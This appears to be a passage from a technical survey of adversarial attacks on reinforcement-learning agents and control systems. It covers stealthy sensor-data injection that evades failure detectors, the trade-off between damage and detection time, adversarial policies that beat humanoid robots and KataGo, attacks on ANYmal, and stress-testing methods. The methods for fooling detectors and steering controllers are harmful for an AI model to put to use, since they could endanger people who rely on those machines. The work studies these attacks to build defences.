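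They also showed ten graduate-level students short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and asked whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. The students marked 34% of unattacked videos as different, compared with 32% of videos with illusory attacks and 81% of videos with SA-RL attacks. The difference for SA-RL is clear, but the test can't establish that illusory attacks are invisible to humans, because it had only ten participants, they misjudged a third of the normal videos, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long.

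### Stealthy attacks on control systems

*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studies a version of this problem for an LQG controller with a failure detector. The attacker controls some of the sensors and wants to make the system unstable without setting off an alarm.

This can happen in the one-state system. If the attacker makes the sensor error grow by exactly 20% per step, so that $d_{t+1} = 1.2\,d_t$, the residual formula gives zero. If the error starts at 0.001, which is too small to notice in the noise, the readings show the machine settling at its target. Meanwhile, the true state drifts in the opposite direction to the error. After 47 steps its magnitude passes 5, beyond which a motor with a limit of 1 cannot bring it back.

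An attacker limited to errors of 0.1 would have to stop the growth at step 26 and would leave a small residual from then on. A second sensor outside the attacker's control would also reveal the attack, because the two readings would drift apart. If the machine's deviation shrank by itself, a consistent false error would have to shrink too, and the attack would fade out. This kind of attack is therefore most dangerous for machines that are unstable without feedback.

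*Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the set of states an undetected attacker can push a linear system into, and uses that set to measure the system's resilience. In *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues propose transforming the sensor outputs with a coding matrix, so that injected data that would otherwise pass the detector produces larger residuals.

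### Damage against detection time

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, work out how quickly a defender can detect an attack on the agent's actions. If the defender accepts one false alarm every $\bar T$ steps on average, the best achievable delay for large $\bar T$ is about

$$\frac{\ln \bar T}{I}$$

where $I$ is the average KL divergence per step between the next states with and without the attack.

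Suppose the one-state system has a gain of 0.4, exact readings and random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who adds a constant $a$ to every command moves the average state by $5a$, and $I = a^2/(2 \times 0.1^2)$. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, an attack with $a = 0.1$ moves the average state by 0.5 and takes about 18 steps to detect. Halving $a$ to 0.05 halves the shift to 0.25 but makes detection take four times as long, about 74 steps. Without any random pushes, the defender would notice the attack after one step.

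In a simulated inventory-control task, Russo and Proutiere compared an attack designed to keep $I$ low with one that only limited the size of each change. The first took roughly three times as long to detect for a similar loss of performance. They also prove that in linear systems the best attack with Gaussian randomness outperforms the best deterministic one, because some of its effect looks like ordinary noise.

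### After the alarm

A detector forces the attacker to do less damage per step, work more slowly or gain control of more sensors. Whether an alarm prevents harm depends on what the agent can do next. Franzmeyer and colleagues count detected attacks as harmless when they adjust their attack scores for detection, but they acknowledge that the agent may have no safe response.

A robot arm above an empty table can usually stop safely when it detects an attack, but a hopping robot that cuts its motors falls over. The attacker may want that fall, and can then set off the alarm on purpose instead of hiding. False alarms do the same damage without an attacker. If the detector raises a false alarm in 3% of normal runs, the robot would use its fallback about 30 times in 1,000 such runs.

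An agent can act on predictions when it distrusts its sensor, as Lin and colleagues' agents do, but this works only for a while if the machine is unstable. In the one-state system, an initial error of 0.01 in the estimated state grows to 0.1 after 13 steps without a trustworthy reading, and passes 5 after 35. Predictions can cover a false alarm or a brief attack, but the controller needs another sensor if the first one stays compromised.

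## Opponents trained to make an agent fail

The detectors in the last section look for inconsistent readings. An opponent in the agent's environment can beat the agent without causing inconsistent readings. The opponent makes only legal moves and alters no pixels, and the agent's sensors report those moves correctly.

*Adversarial Policies* tested this kind of attack on simulated humanoid robots, in games where one side's win is the other side's loss. The restriction matters because a strong player that loses such a game to an opponent who can barely play has made a mistake. In other settings, an opponent can obstruct an agent that is acting correctly. For example, anyone can hold up a car that stops for pedestrians by standing in front of it, and the car is right to stop.

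### Turning two players into one

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. If both are still learning, each one's best move keeps changing. But engineers usually freeze a safety-critical policy once they have validated it, so an attacker can practise against a fixed target. Let $\pi$ be the victim's frozen policy, $a$ its action and $b$ the attacker's action. For the attacker, the next state has probability

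$$T_{\text{att}}(s'|s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, T(s'|s,a,b)$$

As with the learned observation attacks, this leaves an ordinary one-player learning problem. The difference is that the victim now sees the true state, which the attacker helps to determine. (The victims in three of the four robot games had memory, which the formula leaves out, but the attackers trained in the same way.)

The attacker doesn't need to know $\pi$ or $T$. It learns from a positive reward for each win and a negative one for each loss or draw.

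### Winning without standing up

An earlier project had trained the victims by self-play, for between 680 and 1,360 million steps against old versions of their opponents. Self-play might be expected to produce robust players, since they spend all of their training facing opponents trained to beat them. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

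In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The trained attacker won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The attacker's particular contortions mattered, because a blocker that moved at random and one that went completely limp each won less than 1% of games. The runner's losses therefore can't be explained by saying that it had never seen an opponent on the floor and would have been confused by anything strange. In a penalty shootout between two humanoids, the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so that victim was easier to confuse.

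In the paper's best experiment, the program hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. This raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the attacker, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The attacker had therefore been winning almost entirely through what the runner saw. Because a policy with less information could beat the attacker easily, the attacker's wins over the sighted runner meet the stricter definition of an adversarial trajectory, which requires that a competent policy could have survived.

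The attack has limits. In a sumo match between humanoids, a player who falls loses, so the attacker can't win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45%, less than normal opponents did. These matches also counted a fall without contact as a loss, rather than a draw as in the original rules.

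The attacker did much worse still in sumo between four-legged robots. *Adversarial Policies* suggests that this is because the attacker controls fewer inputs, since the victim observes 15 joint positions on a four-legged opponent and 24 on a humanoid. That fits the argument that small changes add up across many inputs. However, four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

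A statistical model of the victim's internal activations, fitted on games against one normal opponent, assigned the lowest likelihood to games against the attacker. The likelihood was almost as low for games against random opponents and, in humanoid sumo, for games against normal opponents that the model hadn't been fitted on. An alarm that used this model to detect attacks would often go off just because the opponent was unfamiliar.

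Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%. A runner that practised only against the attacker forgot how to play normal opponents. When it practised against both the attacker and normal opponents, the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from just under half. A new attacker, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first one had. It also lay on the ground, but it tripped the runner, which is some progress because tripping is at least a way of blocking.

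### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoids weren't especially good at their games, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which was far better than any human.

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, it uses the network to explore possible continuations through Monte Carlo tree search. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

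The attacker used the same kind of network and search, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo, and whenever its search needed KataGo's reply to a move, it got that reply from KataGo's network. The attacker must therefore be able to run the network on any position, but it doesn't need to see the weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game against a strong KataGo and learn little, so training started against an early, weak version and moved to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

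The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won on a technicality, by securing one small corner and leaving a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules used, the scattered stones meant that KataGo got no points for that area. KataGo had trained under those rules, so this was a real mistake, but it is weak evidence about how well KataGo evaluates the board. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

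They repeated the training against this patched version, and the second attacker found something much worse.

### The ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour next to each other along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by filling the last empty crossing beside it, which removes the whole group from the board.

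The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo enclose it in a ring of stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group, which has few empty crossings left and no way out, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game it puts its chance of winning above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the attacker captures the entire ring, a loss large enough to decide the game.

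A person can explain the defence to a novice in a sentence, and amateurs easily beat the attacker, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats any amateur. The three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play works best without such cycles, when beating stronger players means being stronger.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move. Increasing this to ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, only reduced the attacker's win rate to 72% over 50 games. At that setting, a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

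Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two boards, one with a ring and one where a single-stone difference broke the ring. The activations stayed similar until the 26th layer, where a few channels diverged sharply. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. These results suggest that the network processes rings in a distinctive way, but don't explain why it gets them wrong.

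### Other programs and human imitators

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it should have won essentially none of these games. It was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies, and these opponents kept playing different moves.

Humans transferred the attack much better. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help on a public server. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

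The human results matter more than the program's transfer rates for judging who could use such an attack. The expert needed only the records of games that his team's attacker had played against a public copy of KataGo, not the bot's weights or its network's outputs.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect a Go program. Go ought to be a favourable case for defence because the attacker has few legal moves, the program is already superhuman, and the defenders know which attack they have to stop.

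KataGo's developers had begun the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from hand-built positions that contained rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using rings.

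Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against KataGo's December 2023 network. One used a ring of stones. The other found a new trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so a group that the attacker had almost lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

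The developers added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the two-stone attacker's win rate fell from 91% to zero, and the ring attacker's fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker from May 2023 for another 293 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics chip). It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, using a bigger ring.

In each of the second defence's nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained against, given enough search. It also became slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the version it had started from.

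The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. A vision transformer can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals.

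The table shows how attackers trained against each program did. The compute figures include all the earlier training that an attacker built on.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-built positions (December 2023), two-stone attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-built positions (December 2023), ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
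| Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions (May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues put the first attacker's share at 14%, because they had a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.)

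The nine rounds worked better than the 81% suggests. Like an outsider, the separate attacker had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, and its win rate dropped to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. A second separate attacker's win rate dropped from 91% to 5%. The attacker from the last round kept winning when KataGo used many visits, but it had trained against every earlier version. Tseng and colleagues caution that it is hard to predict how training will go, and that the original attacker also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly improved.

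The 467% for the transformer needs a similar correction in the other direction. The transformer had received only 563 GPU-days of training, and most of the attacker's compute had gone into learning to beat KataGo. Adapting the attacker to the transformer took 409 GPU-days. Before that adaptation, it already won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Convolution alone therefore can't be the cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

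### Too few examples, or the wrong lesson from them

These results may mean that playing well on average doesn't make an agent robust in the worst case. Neither KataGo's win rate against normal opponents nor years of use by enthusiasts and professionals had revealed its weakness to the ring. Becoming stronger doesn't automatically help either, since the transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it improved during training.

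The other explanation is self-play. A program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent that builds rings on purpose, because neither side has learned that rings win. After their transformer experiment, Tseng and colleagues call self-play a likely remaining cause, but they leave open that the weakness lies in deep learning more generally. If self-play is the cause, training against a wider range of opponents should close the gap. The compute figures are somewhat encouraging: over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114. A defender that could retrain after each new attack would need far less compute than the attacker, but it would have to fail a few times first, which is acceptable in Go and much less so for a car.

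Missing examples can't be the whole explanation, however. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on ring positions for well over a year, and an attack using a slightly different ring still beat it. KataGo seems to learn each variation mostly separately, whereas a human who has understood one ring can handle all of them. A defender would therefore have to supply enough variations to cover anything an attacker might try, and nobody knows how many that is. Search reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat copies of themselves.

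The self-play explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete, and these experiments don't support the hope that adding examples will be enough. Tseng and colleagues suggest several alternatives that the experiments didn't test: training against a varied population of opponents, using methods that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit, and building programs that keep learning while someone attacks them. Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

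### Searching for bad positions in football

Training an attacker tends to find one weakness at a time. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) look for many at once by searching over starting positions instead of opponents. They apply their method, MADRID, to TiZero, a policy that learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of large-scale training.

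MADRID needs a way to tell a bad position from one that TiZero plays badly. It therefore lets another policy $\pi_R$ take over TiZero's side from the same position, against TiZero ($\pi_T$) as the opponent, and computes

$$V(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

where $V$ is the average result for the first policy: 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for neither within 128 steps. A positive difference means that the other policy did better than TiZero would have done in its place, so at least part of the loss was avoidable. The comparison policies are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots.

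The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's location and keeps the worst position found so far for each cell and each comparison policy. At every step it picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and stores the result if the difference is larger. Keeping one position per cell stops the search from returning many versions of the same mistake.

On random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the comparison policies. On the positions that MADRID found, the comparison policies scored against it about 70% of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues report that in around 90% of these positions a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when it could have moved to a better spot, and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted. In one example, three defenders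 failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

Some of the measured differences are probably luck, because MADRID averages only four repetitions per position and keeps the highest result. If both policies scored half the time from some position, the true difference would be zero, but in about one set of repetitions in 256 the comparison policy would score every time and TiZero never would. A search over many positions will keep some of these chance results.

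MADRID can also place the players anywhere, whereas the Go attacker had to reach its ring through legal moves against an opponent who was trying to win. An opposing team gains little from a position that never comes up in a match. The walking player is a more worrying failure because any opponent can choose to walk.

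## Searching for conditions in which robots and vehicles fail

Engineers who test a robot or a vehicle usually want a narrower search than MADRID's, limited to the pushes, sensor errors, terrain and traffic that the machine could meet. In these tests, a search procedure takes the place of a hostile person, so that the engineers can find a weakness before the machine has an accident.

### The most likely way to fail

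*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) looks for the most likely failure, because finding some failure is often too easy. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid that crash.

They start with a simulator that contains the system under test and a model of its surroundings. At each step the surroundings produce a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of pace, with probability density $p(x_t|s_t)$ in state $s_t$. If $E$ is the set of failure states and $T$ is the last step, the search has to solve

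$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t|s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

This becomes a reinforcement learning problem if the disturbances are the actions of an adversary with the reward

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x|s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure, so the adversary can distinguish a near miss from a harmless run before it has caused any failures. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so a higher return means a more likely sequence. The return is not discounted, because discounting would reduce the penalty for unlikely disturbances late in the run.

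The failure bonus $R_E$ has to be large enough for a crash to score higher than a run without one. Suppose the most likely crash has a log-likelihood 20 below that of an ordinary run in which two cars pass at a distance of 5. With $R_E = 10$, the crash scores 10 below the ordinary run's log-likelihood. The ordinary run loses only 5, for the distance between the cars, so an adversary maximizing the score would choose it over the crash. The crash scores higher only if $R_E$ exceeds 15.

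Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The prototypes were compiled programs with hidden internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator rather than the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so a version of Monte Carlo tree search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

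Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, drawn from a statistical model fitted to radar data. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random simulation found none with any amount of computation they compared. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to react, so the pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft.

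With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In several of them, the system gave all three aircraft the same climb rate to follow. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

The method ranks failures by likelihood but doesn't show how often they happen. The figure for the altitude-crossing encounter, $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, is a probability density, not a probability, so its value depends on the units. With one disturbance per step over 40 steps, switching from feet to metres would multiply it by about $4 \times 10^{20}$. The ranking also depends on the model of the pilots. Lee and colleagues point out that sudden dives towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots get an earlier traffic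 alert that the simulator leaves out.

They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and its predecessor, TCAS, does not. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 near collisions, from only 10 of the starts. The reverse search, for encounters in which only TCAS fails, found 39 from 22 starts. Like MADRID's comparison with other football policies, this method concentrates on failures that another system avoids. The comparison is inexact because, once the two systems give different advice, the same seed can produce different manoeuvres in the two simulations, so a difference in outcome may be due to chance.

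### Failures too rare to meet by chance

The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total risk if many other failures are each only slightly less likely. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) searches for failures and also estimates how often an agent fails overall.

Random testing needs at least $1/\epsilon$ runs to show that the failure rate is below $\epsilon$. If a car company can tolerate one crash per 100 million miles, it has to drive at least 100 million miles to check. (For 95% confidence it needs about three times that distance without a crash.)

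Uesato and colleagues use an adversary that chooses only the starting conditions and leaves the rest of the run to chance. In a driving simulator, it chooses the shape of the track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. For a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet, it chooses the initial pose. A neural network predicts the probability $f(x)$ that the agent will fail from start $x$. The adversary draws a batch of starts from their normal distribution, so ordinary testing could have produced any of them. It then runs the agent from the start with the highest $f$, and repeats both steps until the agent fails.

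The predictor needs failures to learn from, but a good agent rarely fails. The median humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs, so 300,000 test runs, about as many as its training took, would yield about three falls. Uesato and colleagues instead used the falls recorded during training, when the agent was weaker. To explain why this can work, they assume the failure probability is a product $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ is the difficulty of starting condition $x$ and $h$ is the weakness of the agent at training stage $\theta$. A predictor that learns $g$ from weak agents then ranks the starting conditions correctly for the finished agent, even if its estimate of $h$ is far off.

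The table gives the median number of runs across five agents for each task.

| Task | Finding a failure: random | Finding a failure: predictor | Estimating the rate: random | Estimating the rate: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

(The medians cover only the search for a failure. The figures for the rate are the runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true value in 95% of attempts.)

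The median saving in the search was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The saving in time was smaller because the predictor has to be trained. With training included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 runs to find a failure. For one of the five agents, it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those starting conditions while still failing from others.

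Testing dangerous starts more often than they occur exaggerates the failure rate, but the tester can correct for this by giving each failure less weight. Suppose one start in 1,000 is dangerous, and the agent fails from 10% of those and from no others. The true failure rate is one in 10,000. If half of the tests use dangerous starts, they appear 500 times as often as they normally would, so each failure should count as 1/500 of a failure. In 1,000 tests the agent would fail about 50 times, which counts as 0.1 failures, or one in 10,000 tests. A thousand random tests would most likely produce no failures at all.

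To estimate the failure rate, it is best to sample starts in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the start's normal density and $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure. Without the square root, the tester would sample starts that look safe too rarely, and an occasional failure from one of them would get an enormous weight in the estimate. This method saves fewer tests when estimating the rate than when finding one failure, because the estimate has to cover every way in which the agent fails.

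Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor's help, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing.

The main weakness is the assumption that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If it fails in a new way, the predictor may steer the tests away from that failure, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against new failures that are common enough for random testing to find, but not against very rare ones.

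In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched over the environment itself. DeepMind (2019), where several of these researchers worked, reports in a summary of the work that agents navigating a 3D world matched humans on average but completely failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. A failure in a simple maze is much more likely to be caused by a flaw in the policy than a failure in a huge labyrinth, where the agent might have had no chance.

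### Making a four-legged robot fall

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for conditions in which a physical robot, the four-legged ANYmal, fails. One of the controllers they attacked rarely fails in ordinary use and had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves.

Against this controller, the attacker could use three kinds of disturbance:

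- False orientation readings, with errors of up to 3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw.
- Speed commands, up to 0.5 metres per second in each horizontal direction and 0.5 radians per second for turning.
- Pushes on the feet of up to 15 newtons along each axis, in simulation only.

Shi and colleagues based the 3-degree limit on a test on a flat indoor floor, where the error in the robot's estimate of its orientation, measured against motion-capture cameras, peaked at almost 3 degrees. They also prevented the attacker from changing any disturbance by more than a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so a disturbance took at least 0.2 seconds to build from zero to full strength.

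The attacker is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + c_1 g_z + c_2(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\left(0, \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1\right)$$

The first term penalizes the attacker by a fixed amount for every step on which the robot hasn't failed. The others reward it for tilting the robot ($g_z$), rocking it ($\omega$) and driving joint torques $\tau_j$ past their limits. Like the miss distance in adaptive stress testing, they reward progress before the first fall.

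SA-RL, the learned observation attack described earlier, rewards the attacker with the negative of the victim's reward. Shi and colleagues also tried this reward, but the attacker learned to make the robot walk badly without falling. The attacker was rewarded when the robot was penalized for walking badly, and a fall would have ended those penalties.

An attacker trained this way tends to jump between the extremes of its range, which real sensor errors seldom do. To get smoother sequences, Shi and colleagues added a penalty of

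$$\lambda \prod_i \|\theta^i\|_\infty$$

where $\theta^i$ holds the weights of the attacker's layer $i$. Each layer can enlarge a change in its input by at most its norm. With norms of 2, 3 and 4, the output can change by at most 24 times as much as the input, so keeping the product small stops the attack from jumping when the robot's state has barely changed.

The method was first tried in simulation on a simpler controller, with pushes of up to 100 newtons on the body along each of two axes. Four standard push tests, including constant pushes and short impacts, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made the robot fall every time.

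One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also had five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded. Those three took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average to make it fall, compared with 1.4 seconds for a learned attacker restricted to joystick-like speeds. The attacker had practised in simulation beforehand, and people might also do better with more time. Still, the results show that a short session of manual testing can easily miss the problem.

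Within the limits, none of the three kinds of disturbance made the competition controller fail by itself, but any two together did. False orientation readings and speed commands together destabilised both the simulated robot and the real one on flat ground. The real robot was stopped before it fell, to protect the hardware. When Shi and colleagues scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the attack failed on both robots. In simulation, an attacker that could sense the terrain first turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs and then tipped it over.

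The 3-degree errors are realistic in size, but Shi and colleagues didn't estimate how likely the whole sequence is. Ordinary errors would rarely occur in the most damaging order together with the most damaging commands. Shi and colleagues' limits only keep each disturbance plausible on its own, whereas Lee and colleagues' objective addresses the likelihood of the whole sequence.

Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated robot run by a model predictive controller, which plans movements from an explicit model of the physics instead of using a trained policy. So replacing a neural network with conventional control would not automatically solve the problem.

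They then retrained the competition controller in simulation. It faced the learned attacker with a probability of 5% and the usual random disturbances otherwise, because too many attacks could make it overcautious. New attackers trained against the retrained controller failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator added pushes. On four kinds of terrain, its average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the robot had quickly fallen with the original controller. This is encouraging because the attacks hadn't been designed to imitate either surface.

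This went much better than retraining KataGo, which kept losing to new attackers. One possible reason is that the robot's attacker had to stay within narrow ranges, while a Go opponent can build an enormous variety of positions. Another is that the new search missed some weaknesses, because each training run tends to settle on one way of making the robot fall and the attacks left out the controller's 208 terrain-height readings.

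A smaller experiment shows that one round of retraining can leave weaknesses. Shi and colleagues trained the simpler controller without sideways pushes, and the first attacker toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Retraining fixed that, but a second attacker found that the robot was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. After another round of retraining, the robot better resisted pushes from both sides.

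### From altered video to a crash

All of these searches let the machine react to each disturbance. An easier way to test a driving network is to alter recorded video and measure how much its steering output changes. This test is open-loop because the output has no effect on the next frame, and its results can overstate or understate the danger.

Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second. It is 1.8 metres wide and its lane is 3.5 metres wide, so it can stray 0.85 metres from the centre before it crosses a line. Let $y$ be its distance from the centre in metres and $\psi$ its heading error in radians. A simple lane-keeping controller gives

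$$\dot y = 20\,\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = -0.0125\,y - \psi + e$$

where $\dot y$ and $\dot\psi$ are rates of change per second and $e$ is the steering error caused by the attack. Suppose the recorded video comes from a car that stays close to the centre with its heading within half a degree of straight. Three attacks then compare as follows:

| Attack | Steering error on the recording | Result with the car reacting |
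|---|---|---|
| Error that changes sign every frame, at 20 frames per second | 3° per second | Strays about 2 centimetres |
| Steady error | 0.7° per second | Crosses the line after about 7 seconds |
| False report that the car is centred and straight | About 0.5° per second at most | Can cross the line after about 5 seconds |

The alternating attack has almost no effect because the car barely begins to turn before the error reverses, even though this attack looks the most dangerous on the recording. The steady attack pushes the car sideways until the controller's correction cancels it, at $y = e/0.0125$, or 0.98 metres from the centre. With a steady error of 0.5 degrees per second, the car would settle at 0.70 metres and stay in its lane, although its steering would be wrong in every recorded frame.

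The false report is the hardest to detect on a recording because the car in the video really is almost centred and straight. On the road, a car that starts half a degree off course drifts sideways by 17 centimetres per second, and the controller never corrects the drift.

Whether a car that crosses a line crashes also depends on who or what is on the other side, and a search over traffic can look for that. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends Lee and colleagues' method to cars and looks for pedestrian movements that lead to a collision. Deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. The paper leaves more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians, and a stricter definition of the events to search for, to later work.

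Such a model can also make a closed-loop test misleading. If the simulated pedestrian keeps walking when a real one would jump back, the search will report collisions that would seldom happen. A search can also miss failures if it defines them too narrowly. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attack on a learned driving policy could cause a traffic jam instead of a crash. A search that counts only collisions would not record a failure if a car stopped in the middle of a junction and stayed there.

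## Attacks on robots that follow camera images and written instructions

Each controller in the previous section had one job, such as walking or keeping aircraft apart. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that can do many jobs, because a person gives it a written instruction for each one. It takes the instruction and camera images as input and outputs motor actions, so an attacker can alter either the text or the images.

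### The instruction as a setting

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a bowl on a stove. The network receives this sentence and the current camera image, and it outputs a short sequence of actions called a chunk. Each action is typically seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and queries the network again:

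$$a_k = \Pi(\tau, o_k)$$

Here $o_k$ is the image at query $k$, $a_k$ is the chunk and $\tau$ is the instruction. The image changes at every query, but the instruction stays the same for the whole run.

The instruction sets the robot's target, much as the temperature setting does for a thermostat. In the one-state system from the section on feedback, it would correspond to the controller's target position. A false reading disturbs the machine on its way to the target, and feedback may correct the disturbance. If an attacker changes the target, feedback helps the attacker, because it corrects every deviation from the wrong target.

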